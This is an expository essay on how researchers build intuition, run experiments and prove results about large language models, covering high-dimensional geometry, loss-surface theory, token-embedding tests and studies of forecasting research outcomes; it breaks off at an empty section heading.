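# Intuition, testing and proof in the study of large language models

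## What counts as intuition, evidence and proof about a large model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Chatbots and coding agents are built on this computation. Developers use an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's predictions, so nobody writes down the rules the finished program follows. To learn how it behaves, researchers start from hunches, run experiments, fit formulas to their measurements and, in a few cases, prove theorems. These activities provide very different degrees of support for a claim.

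### What a language model computes

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a sequence of layers. A layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Many layers also contain attention, an operation that combines the vector at one position with information from the vectors at earlier positions. The numbers a layer computes are its activations. After the last layer, the program turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To write a sentence, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

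The stored numbers are the parameters, or weights. Their values determine whether a model produces gibberish or fluent text, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025). A large model can have billions or trillions of them. Printed in 14-point type, the parameters of a 200-billion-parameter model would fill 46 square miles of paper, roughly the area of San Francisco, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens*.

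Training sets these numbers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a learning system by four components: the network, the data, an objective and an update rule. For a language model the data are texts, and the objective is a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The basic update rule is

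θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the parameters after t steps, and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each step therefore moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers usually then train the model further on other objectives, such as human ratings of answers, using the same kind of small, repeated corrections.

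### Three spaces

In this field, "high-dimensional space" can refer to three different things. One is the space of a model's parameters. A dimension is one number that can vary, so a model with 200 billion parameters is a single point in a space of 200 billion dimensions. The point moves during training and stops when training ends. Pictures of a "loss landscape" with hills and valleys show how the loss varies across this space.

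Activations lie in a much smaller space, often with thousands of dimensions for one layer at one position in the text, and they change with every input. When a researcher proposes that a model represents some property of the text as a direction, the direction is in this space. The total number of activations is still large. A 1,000-token text produces 200 million of them in a model with 50 layers and 4,000 numbers per vector.

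The third space is the set of possible inputs. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n texts of length n. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This set is finite and has gaps, since nothing lies halfway between two tokens, whereas parameters and activations vary almost continuously. An argument that works in one of the three spaces may not work in another. A claim that a model "never" gives a certain answer applies to every possible input, but any test can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

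Simon and colleagues point out that a model's developer can measure every weight, activation, gradient and loss value. They attribute the difficulty of understanding the model to its complexity, since its parts interact nonlinearly and in enormous numbers, and the training texts are hard to describe simply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom held neural networks to be inscrutable black boxes, a description that fits the view of an outside customer who sees only the answers. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the parameters to a compiled computer program without its readable source code, where a person can inspect every digit of the file and still have no idea what the program does.

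### Intuition, before and after rigour

An intuition here is a judgement about how a system behaves that someone makes before or without an explicit derivation or test. Mathematicians have long thought about such judgements because they rely on them daily but do not accept them as proof.

The mathematician Terence Tao divides a mathematical education into three stages. In the pre-rigorous stage, students learn informally from examples and pictures, and take a derivative to be the slope of a curve. In the rigorous stage, they relearn the same material with exact definitions. In the post-rigorous stage, they return to informal thinking, with intuitions that the formal work has corrected. According to Tao's advice page *On requests for career advice*, the purpose of rigour is to destroy bad intuition "while clarifying and elevating good intuition", and ideally every heuristic argument suggests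 its rigorous counterpart. A philosopher's commentary, *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), recasts this as a dialogue in which intuition proposes a hypothesis and rigour plays the opponent. On that reading, much of mathematical training is learning to raise the opponent's objections oneself.

A bad intuition can be very persuasive. In *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, Poincaré (1905) gave the example of the false belief that every continuous curve has a tangent, which earlier mathematicians would have called evident. He traced the error to how people picture curves. They imagine a thin band, with a width that the mathematical curve lacks, and a straight band can always be laid against a curved one so that the two overlap slightly without crossing. Poincaré still thought people could reason about things they cannot picture. Geometers, for example, reason without trouble about a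 polygon with a thousand sides, which nobody can visualise.

Researchers who study large models mostly have to do without Tao's middle stage, because they do not yet have a settled theory to correct their intuitions, so they use experiments instead. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* describes how Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, then at OpenAI, tried to train a language model to add two numbers. The models memorised the sums they had seen and failed on new ones. The pair accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, long after they would normally have given up, and found that the models could now add. Their judgement about when learning had stopped was sensible but wrong, and they had no theorem that could have shown this beforehand.

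George Polya's *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics* (preface dated 1953) gave the standard account of the reasoning between a hunch and a proof. Polya separated demonstrative reasoning, which is "safe, beyond controversy, and final", from plausible reasoning, which is provisional and has no agreed rules. The physicist's inductive evidence and the lawyer's circumstantial evidence are plausible reasoning, and so is most of what a mathematician does before a proof exists, since one has to guess a theorem before proving it. The skill lies in telling a more reasonable guess from a less reasonable one. *Is it plausible* (2012) lists the usual materials: analogies with things already known to be true, computations, and special cases. These can mislead, and they all have counterparts in work on language models, where a researcher may argue from a smaller model, a batch of test prompts, or a one-layer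 network simple enough to solve.

Polya held that demonstrative reasoning cannot by itself yield new knowledge about the world. A trained network is an unusual case because people study it by experiment, like a new material, but once its parameters are fixed it is also a completely specified mathematical function. If the hardware computes that function correctly, it is therefore possible to prove a particular fact about a particular model, which physicists cannot do for a particular star.

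### Finding a claim and supporting it

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people assess it. The terms are often associated with Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes Karl Popper, who drew the distinction sharply. He held that how an idea occurred to someone is a matter for psychology and has no bearing on whether the idea is justified. Later philosophers objected that discovery is more than a flash of insight, and that people can study and improve the reasoning that leads to a promising hypothesis. They still agreed that no such procedure guarantees a correct hypothesis.

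Mathematicians separate intuition from proof in practice. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) recounts how G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood spent years proving claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had reached by an intuition neither of them could fully reconstruct. Ramanujan's record was a reason to take his next claim seriously and spend time on it, but believing the claim required a proof.

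There is some debate about what counts as a proof. In the classical account, a proof moves from stated assumptions to a conclusion through small steps that are certainly correct. Published proofs skip many steps, and *Rigour and Intuition* (Tatton-Brown, 2019) argues for a workable standard in which every non-trivial inference must be one that somebody could prove in greater detail. Readers rarely demand that detail. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how experienced mathematicians judge an argument by its "smell" well before checking it, and rely on this more as papers pass a hundred pages. This works tolerably for human authors, whose weak arguments tend to look weak, but less well for AI-written arguments, which can look flawless and still contain elementary mistakes.

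Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so mathematicians don't have to rely on intuition to judge whether the proof is correct. Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. But such a proof may also be one that no human understands. Similarly, a derivation that works through a network's arithmetic may establish what the network does without helping anyone understand how it does it.

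### Five kinds of support for one claim

The claim "this model reports the largest number in its input" becomes exact if the input is a list of ten whole numbers from 0 to 99 and "reports" means that the model gives its highest probability to the correct answer. There are 100^10, or 10^20, such lists.

A researcher might have a hunch that a trained network can probably find a maximum, because attention lets it compare positions and finding a maximum needs only comparisons. That is enough to justify spending an afternoon on a test. But the hunch doesn't establish how often the network fails or on which inputs, and it gives a colleague with a different hunch no reason to change their mind.

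In a repeated experiment, the researcher runs the model on randomly drawn lists and counts its mistakes. Suppose it makes none on 10,000 lists. If the true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The researcher may then state with 95% confidence that the model errs on fewer than 0.03% of lists drawn in this way. The model could still give up to 3 × 10^16 wrong answers among all possible lists. The result also depends on how the lists were drawn. Only about one random list in a thousand has all ten numbers below 50, so the experiment would contain around ten such lists, and a model that failed on many lists of small numbers could pass it.

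An empirical law is a simple formula that fits measurements across many networks, without a derivation from first principles. Here the researcher would train several dozen networks of different sizes on the task and might find that the error rate E follows E = a·N^(−b), where N is the number of parameters and a and b are fitted constants. If b were 0.5, a network four times as large would make half as many errors. The researcher could use this law to predict the error rate of a network that nobody has trained, which the experiment on one model does not allow. The prediction is an average, so it does not identify which lists the network will get wrong, and it is risky outside the range of sizes in the data.

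A theorem about a class of models can be proved without measurements. For example, attention computes a weighted average, and with suitable weights this average can be rounded to give the largest number in any list of ten whole numbers from 0 to 99. Let the weight on each number x be proportional to e^(βx) for some constant β, and let M be the largest number in the list. Every smaller number is at least 1 below M, so its weight is at most e^(−β). There are at most nine smaller numbers, and each lowers the average by at most 99 times its weight, so the average lies within 891·e^(−β) of M. For β = 10 that is about 0.04, and rounding to the nearest whole number returns M on every one of the 10^20 lists. For lists of n whole numbers from 0 to K, the same argument works whenever β exceeds ln(2(n − 1)K).

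This proves that a network containing attention and a rounding step can find the maximum. It does not establish whether training ever produces such a network, so the theorem may be less useful than the 10,000 trials for understanding the model being studied. Poincaré distinguished mathematical truths about whatever satisfies a definition from the question of whether a given real object satisfies it, which only experience can settle. Here, that would mean examining the model's weights.

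A proof about one trained model starts from that model's parameters. The simplest method is to run the model on every possible input. For lists of four numbers that means 10^8 runs, which is feasible. For lists of ten, at a billion runs a second, it would take more than 3,000 years. The alternative is to reason from the parameters and cover huge groups of lists at once, for example by showing that the model's attention weights stay close enough to the e^(βx) pattern for the argument above to hold. The result might be a guarantee that the model answers correctly on at least a stated percentage of all lists, including lists nobody has run. Researchers have proved bounds of this type for small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to find a maximum. A second model trained from a different random start would need its own proof because its parameters differ.

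All of this assumes the exact version of the claim. For a commercial chatbot, someone would first have to decide whether "a dozen", a date, or the "seven" in a film title counts as a number in the input. An experimenter can settle such cases as they turn up, but a proof needs a definition that covers all of them from the start.

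## How space with thousands of dimensions differs from the space we can picture

Researchers describe language models with words from ordinary geometry, such as directions, distances between tokens, and hills and valleys in the loss. People learn what these words mean in three dimensions, and some of what they learn is false in a space with thousands. They can't correct these mistakes by picturing the space, but they often can with a short calculation.

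The calculations need only two definitions. The length of a vector with d entries is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is Pythagoras's theorem with more terms. To find the cosine of the angle between two vectors, one multiplies matching entries, adds the products and divides by both lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular.

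### Where the volume of a ball lies

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In d dimensions the factor is 2^d. Similarly, shrinking the radius of a d-dimensional ball to 99% multiplies its volume by 0.99^d, so the thin outer shell between the two balls holds a fraction 1 − 0.99^d of the original volume.

In a three-dimensional ball, the shell that makes up the outermost 1% of the radius holds about 3% of the volume. In 1,000 dimensions, the same shell holds about 99.996% of the volume, because the part inside it holds only 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, of the total. Half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.07% of the radius.

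In a space with thousands of dimensions, a cloud of random points can have almost none near its centre. Suppose each of a vector's d entries is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length is a sum of d terms that average 1, so it comes out close to d. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all the vectors have a length near 31.6, give or take about 0.7, whereas most people sketching the cloud on paper would put most of the dots near the middle. The density is highest at the centre, but there is hardly any volume there. The average of 1,000 such vectors has a length of about 1, so it resembles none of them. Mathematicians use the term concentration of measure for this effect, in which a quantity that depends a little on each of many independent numbers hardly varies.

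### Nearly perpendicular directions

Two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. Rotating the whole space does not change the angle between them, so we can assume the first direction runs along the first axis. If a vector of length 1 represents the second direction, the cosine of the angle is that vector's first coordinate. In d dimensions, the squares of the vector's coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size. In three dimensions that is 0.58, an angle of 55 degrees. In 12,288 dimensions, the width of the vectors in OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, it is 0.009, or about half a degree from perpendicular.

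The volume calculation also gives the chance of a larger cosine. The unit vectors whose first coordinate is at least ε form a cap on the surface of the ball. The cap's share of the surface equals the share of the ball's volume inside the cone that joins the cap to the centre. For any ε up to about 0.7, this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²), centred a distance ε along the axis. Its share of the volume is then at most (1 − ε²)^(d/2), which is no more than exp(−dε²/2). Adding the cap on the opposite side gives

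P(|cosine| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

For d = 12,288 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 4 × 10^−27.

If we draw m directions at random, they form fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with a cosine beyond ±ε is less than m² exp(−dε²/2). If m is no larger than exp(dε²/4), this expected number is below 1, so at least one possible draw contains no such pair. The space can therefore hold about exp(dε²/4) directions with every pair nearly perpendicular. For d = 12,288 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 30.72, which gives roughly 2 × 10^13 directions, all between 84 and 96 degrees apart. Only 12,288 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. The idea that a model can store many more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions, rests on this count.

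The tolerance is squared in the exponent, so a small change in it greatly changes the number of directions the formula guarantees. At ε = 0.05, the formula guarantees only about 2,200 directions in 12,288 dimensions, fewer than the 12,288 that the axes provide. For GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model with vectors of 768 entries, it guarantees six at ε = 0.1.

Small overlaps can also add up. Suppose a vector is the sum of 100 unit directions, and someone tries to read off one of them by multiplying its entries by the vector's matching entries and adding the results. That direction contributes 1, and the other 99 contribute their cosines with it. The packing result allows those cosines to be about 0.009 in size with random signs, in which case they add up to roughly 0.09 and do little harm. It also allows every one of them to be +0.1, in which case they add up to 9.9, far more than the 1 being measured.

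### Fitting many points into fewer dimensions

William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published a lemma in 1984 that extends this reasoning from angles to distances. Take any n points, in a space of any dimension, and choose a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. There is a linear map into k dimensions that changes the squared distance between every pair of points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. In one common version of the lemma, it is enough that

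k ≥ 4 ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

The formula does not include the original number of dimensions. For a million points and a tolerance of 10%, about 11,800 dimensions are enough, whether the points started in 100,000 dimensions or in a billion. Increasing the number of points from a million to a billion requires only about one and a half times as many dimensions.

The proof uses a suitably scaled random projection as the map. By concentration of measure, this projection almost always leaves the squared length of the vector between two given points nearly unchanged. The chance of a large error for one pair is so small that the sum of these chances over all pairs is below 1, so at least one projection works for every pair. A user can draw the projection without looking at the data, and can draw again if a check finds a pair with a large error.

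The guarantee covers only the n chosen points. Any linear map into fewer dimensions sends some directions to zero, so different points outside the set can end up in the same place. A 10% error in distance can also change which of several points is nearest, because distances between random points in high dimensions are nearly equal. This matters for search systems that rank documents by the closeness of their vectors. The dimension of the vectors also limits which results these systems can return.

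### Can training get stuck?

A popular argument uses only the number of dimensions to conclude that training a large model cannot get stuck. On a landscape with two horizontal directions, a walker who only goes downhill can get stuck in a local minimum, such as a hollow high on a mountainside, where every direction leads up. A model with 175 billion parameters has 175 billion directions to move in, and according to the argument, at least one of them must lead down.

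Gradient descent stops only at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, are the curvatures at that point along N perpendicular directions, where N is the number of parameters. The point is a local minimum if all the curvatures are positive, and a saddle point, like a mountain pass, if some are positive and some negative. If each curvature were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance that all N are positive would be 2^−N. That is about 10^−30 for 100 parameters, and for 175 billion it is a decimal point followed by more than 50 billion zeros.

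The calculation treats the signs of the curvatures as independent coin flips, which they need not be. For example, if the loss is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, the origin is a minimum in any number of dimensions, and the loss rises from it in all 175 billion directions.

Even a matrix of random numbers does not have independent eigenvalues. For a 2 × 2 matrix from the standard family of random symmetric matrices, the chance that both eigenvalues are positive is 14.6%, compared with 25% if their signs were independent coin flips. Dean and Majumdar studied large matrices in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*. The eigenvalues are distributed like electric charges on a line that repel one another, so they are very unlikely to all be positive. For an N × N matrix, the probability falls roughly as exp(−0.2747 N²), where the constant is (ln 3)/4. For N =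 100 that is about 10^−1193. Assuming independence overestimates this probability by more than a thousand orders of magnitude, so minima are even rarer than that assumption implies.

The Hessian of a loss function is not a typical member of that family either, since the family's eigenvalues are as likely to be negative as positive. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) reviewed a better model in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. It comes from physicists' work on the critical points of random smooth functions of many variables, where the balance of eigenvalues depends on the function's value at the critical point. When that value is high, many eigenvalues are negative. At lower values the whole set of eigenvalues shifts in the positive direction, and near the function's minimum all of them are positive. Critical points with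 a high loss are therefore almost always saddles, and almost all local minima have a loss close to the best possible. This claim is more modest than the popular one because it allows for many local minima, provided most of them are good.

Dauphin and colleagues then checked whether real networks follow this pattern. They trained small networks on images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, searched for critical points with Newton's method, and computed the curvatures at each one. They used Newton's method because it converges on saddles as readily as on minima. As the theory predicts, points with a higher loss had a larger share of downward directions. But the curvatures did not follow the predicted distribution. A great many were close to zero, so the surface around these points is nearly flat in many directions.

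Flatness matters because training can take too long to follow a nearly flat path down. Suppose the curvature along the only downhill direction is −0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step then multiplies the distance from the saddle along that direction by 1.0001, and a thousandfold increase takes about 69,000 steps. Someone watching the loss would probably conclude that training had finished. In one experiment by Dauphin and colleagues, a network with seven hidden layers stalled at a squared error of 1.0 under ordinary gradient descent, although it had not reached a minimum. When they switched to an algorithm designed to leave saddles quickly, the error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69.

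In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) tried to derive the good-minima picture from the structure of a network rather than from results about random functions. They considered a simple network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and wrote its output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where each path contributes the input value times the weights along it. Under certain assumptions, the loss then has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicists' model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already counted the critical points of that model. Its lowest critical points lie in a band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

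The assumptions are severe. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has a million paths, and each input feeds 10,000 of them. Choromanska and colleagues nevertheless treated the input values on the million paths as independent random numbers. They also assumed that each path switches on at random with the same probability, whatever the input. They acknowledged that some of their assumptions might be unrealistic, but reported that simulated networks behaved much like the model.

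Later researchers kept the mathematics but largely gave up the claim of equivalence. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) replaced the ReLU with other nonlinear functions to test how much of the argument still held, and reported both strengths and weaknesses in the spin-glass approach. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work uses functions like those of a spin glass as a simplified setting for studying gradient descent, and no longer derives explicit links between networks and spin glasses.

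Two simple cases suggest that the number of dimensions doesn't determine whether a loss has bad local minima. One is a network with two parameters that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and whose task is to return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². The gradient is zero wherever ab = 1, where the loss is also zero, and at a = b = 0, which is a saddle because the curvatures there are +2 and −2. This loss has only two dimensions, but it has no bad local minimum because of the algebra of multiplying a by b. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved a similar result in 1989 for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function.

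A network with billions of parameters can be at a very bad local minimum, even though there are billions of directions in which to move. Suppose everything passes through a first layer of ReLU units, each of which adds a constant to its sum before applying the ReLU. If those constants are so negative that every unit outputs zero on every training example, the rest of the network receives the same input each time and gives one fixed answer. If that is the best fixed answer available, the network is at a local minimum, because no small change to the parameters turns a unit back on, and so none lowers the loss.

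Ordinary random starting values keep training away from that spot, and the popular conclusion may well be right about what usually happens. Choromanska and colleagues note that researchers who trained larger networks several times kept getting very similar performance, which suggests that the places where training ends are about equally good. But the explanation has to involve the architecture, the data and the starting values, because the number of directions is the same for a network that trains well and for one whose first layer is dead.

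### Trained vectors are not random

The packing result and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma prove that certain arrangements of vectors exist, and that random vectors usually come close to them. These results may not describe the vectors inside a trained model, because training may produce quite different arrangements.

The easiest vectors to examine are the token embeddings, which a model looks up in a table to replace the tokens of its input. Lee (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found that models in the same family often have token embeddings with similar relative orientations. They are similar enough that a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, can work in a second model of a different width. If each table were drawn independently at random, the angles between embeddings in one model would not help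 predict those in another.

Researchers often make a stronger assumption about the arrangement, called the manifold hypothesis, which holds that data with thousands of coordinates lie close to a smooth manifold with far fewer dimensions. A manifold is a space that looks flat at close range and has the same dimension everywhere, like the surface of the Earth. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) states the hypothesis in a form that a statistical test can reject.

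Robinson and colleagues start from one token and count the others within a distance r of it. Doubling r multiplies the count by about 4 on a two-dimensional sheet and by about 8 in a solid region. In general the count grows like r^k, where k is the dimension, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope k. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, for example, the slope is about 53. If the slope changes by more than chance would explain, they reject the manifold hypothesis at that token. Their threshold is a p-value of 0.001, meaning that a change this large would occur by chance in one test out of a thousand.

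They also tested a looser assumption, which they call a fibre bundle. A long, narrow strip of paper looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from far away, so the slope drops from 2 to 1 as r grows. In a fibre bundle, the slope can drop like this but cannot increase, so a significant increase rules out the looser assumption too.

The results for four open models were as follows.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fibre bundle |
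|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

Most of the irregular tokens in GPT-2 can only begin a word. Some that failed the looser test, such as "affect" and "wins", can be either nouns or verbs. Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may cause the irregularity.

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for between 0.10% and 0.14% of tokens, close to its significance threshold of 0.1%. At that threshold, 50,000 uncorrected tests on a perfect manifold would produce about 50 false alarms. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. As a rough check, multiplying each model's smallest p-value by its vocabulary size still gives a result below 0.01 for all four models. This is good evidence that each model has at least one irregular token,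 which is enough to violate the manifold hypothesis, but the total counts are less certain.

The test has other limits. It is valid only at distances below the "reach" of the surface, a measure of how sharply it bends, and Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. A manifold with very tight bends could produce the same rejections. When the test does not reject a token, that does not establish that the surface is smooth. Robinson and colleagues also argue that prompts containing irregular tokens should produce less stable responses. They support this with a theorem about generic transformers but do not run the experiment.

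Their second argument was that the estimated dimension varies enormously from token to token. At short distances in GPT-2, the middle half of the estimates ran from 20 to 531. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traced most of this spread to a side effect of near-perpendicularity. Embedding tables contain a cluster of unusually short vectors near the origin. Two ordinary vectors of length ρ are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras they lie about 1.41ρ apart, but each lies only about ρ from the cluster. The short vectors are therefore the nearest neighbours of almost every token, all at nearly the same distance. As r passes ρ, the number of neighbours within distance r jumps from almost none to hundreds, which produces a very high dimension estimate.

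Quemy ran the released test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, then removed the shortest tenth of the vectors and ran it again. The median dimension at short distances fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens above 300 fell from 82% to zero. The formal rejections of the manifold hypothesis only fell from three tokens to two, so the short vectors do not explain them, although a significance threshold of 0.001 could produce that many by chance in a sample of 4,000. Removing the short vectors also eliminated a trend that others had reported in the Pythia models, where the dimension of the table seemed to grow from 27 to 122 as the models got larger. Without those vectors, it stays between about 10 and 17, in tables whose vectors have 768 to 5,120 entries. The trained vectors evidently do not spread into all the available dimensions, as random vectors would.

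*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites the test and assumes only that small neighbourhoods of related tokens lie near a manifold, or near a few manifolds joined together. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the test concerns the embedding table, before the model has combined a token with its context, and reports that the activations in later layers do lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Its evidence is again a set of dimension estimates. The usual estimators assume that the points come from a manifold, so a low estimate cannot confirm that one exists.

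## How well people and AI systems predict the results of experiments

A short calculation can correct a mistaken picture of high-dimensional space, but researchers have no formula for predicting whether a new training method will beat the old one. They have to guess, because they have far more ideas than they can test. They can measure how accurate these guesses are by recording each one before the experiment and counting how many turn out to be right.

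### When experience makes intuition reliable

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman started from opposite views of expert intuition and worked out when it deserves trust. Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who usually thought of only one plan and did well with it. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how each would perform, but later learned from the training school's statistics that his assessments were nearly worthless.

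In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, which are things an expert can notice that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with fast, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Share prices already reflect any public information that would predict them, so a trader has no such signs to learn. Kahneman and Klein also warn against relying on an expert's confidence, because people cannot tell whether their own hunches come from skill.

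Small machine-learning experiments meet both conditions fairly well. If a run takes ten minutes, a researcher can see almost 50 results in a working day, and each is a number that can be compared with the last. An AI system that writes proofs for a proof assistant gets even clearer feedback, since the proof assistant accepts or rejects each one. Research projects are slower. In one set of projects that Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used as a test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, expert researchers took an average of 103 hours to try one idea for prompting a language model. At that rate, a person working full time could test about 20 ideas a year.

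Very large training runs are even less useful for building intuition. Each can take months, and developers usually do it only once, with many changes since the previous model. If the new model turns out well, they can't tell which decision was responsible, because they have no second run that differs in only that decision. They can forecast a large run's loss from scaling laws fitted to smaller runs, but this doesn't give them practice at judging individual design choices.

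Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. AI research has a milder version of this problem, because a researcher who drops an idea never finds out whether it would have worked. Burda and Edwards would have kept thinking that their models could not learn addition if they had not accidentally left some runs going.

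Experts are usually skilled at only some of the tasks in their field. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who are skilled at one task and carry their confidence over to a related task where they have no skill. A researcher with a good record of predicting the results of ten-minute runs could easily be overconfident about a ten-week run.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen and colleagues tested researchers' hunches. Each question describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The task is to predict which will win on more of a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. They took the methods and results from conference papers, threw out ties, and paid students to check the questions against the papers. This gave 1,585 pairs for testing. In each pair, at least one method appeared after June 1, 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their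 main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They kept another 6,000 pairs for training.

They then recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language, and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. Each judgement took an expert about nine minutes. The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about chance. The experts also didn't share much of an intuition. An individual's answer matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% if all five had tossed coins. Taking only the best expert on each topic raises the accuracy to 60%, but picking that expert requires knowing the answers.

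The AI system in this comparison was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, here the 6,000 pairs and their outcomes. The system could also search for older papers and summarise them. It was right for 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%). Random guessing would get at least that many right about 4% of the time, so this small test is only moderate evidence that the system does better than guessing. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77% of the time, which luck cannot explain.

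Models without this training did poorly. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and other leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did about as badly. The experts answered each question once, but Wen and colleagues asked the models each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. Under this strict rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so the untrained models may have had some useful knowledge that their sensitivity to order concealed.

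The tuned system's skill looks a lot like intuition. Kahneman and Klein observe that skilled people often cannot name the cues they use, and the system similarly learned to predict from results without explanations. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone, it reached 77% accuracy, but when they trained it on written reasoning that had led to correct answers, it stayed at 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was bad, since it came from a model that was itself near chance.

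A system that learns this way might pick up a shortcut, such as always preferring the more complicated idea. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose shortcuts and kept 289 that they could test. Averaged over these shortcuts, the system's accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and 68.5% on pairs where it gives the wrong one. The system apparently relies on such shortcuts to some extent, but it is still right most of the time when they give the wrong answer.

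A bigger concern is that published pairs are a selected sample. Authors choose which rival methods to compare with their own, and a method that loses to all of them rarely becomes a conference paper. Someone deciding what to try next has to choose among unfiltered ideas. Wen and colleagues therefore tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas, about half from an AI system and half from human experts, which other researchers had already implemented. Removing ties left 33 pairs, each comparing a new idea with its baseline. The system was right about 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this part of the evidence is weak.

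In neuroscience, human experts did better than chance but worse than language models. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, each made up of a genuine abstract from a recent journal article and a copy with an altered result. The neuroscientists picked the genuine one 63.4% of the time, and language models averaged 81.4%. Wen and colleagues consider this an easier task than theirs, because the two texts differ only in the reported result. Both people and models were right more often when they were more confident. The pairs that people found hard overlapped little with those that models found hard (a correlation of 0.15), which suggests that a combined forecast could be more accurate than either alone.

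### Predicting the size of an improvement

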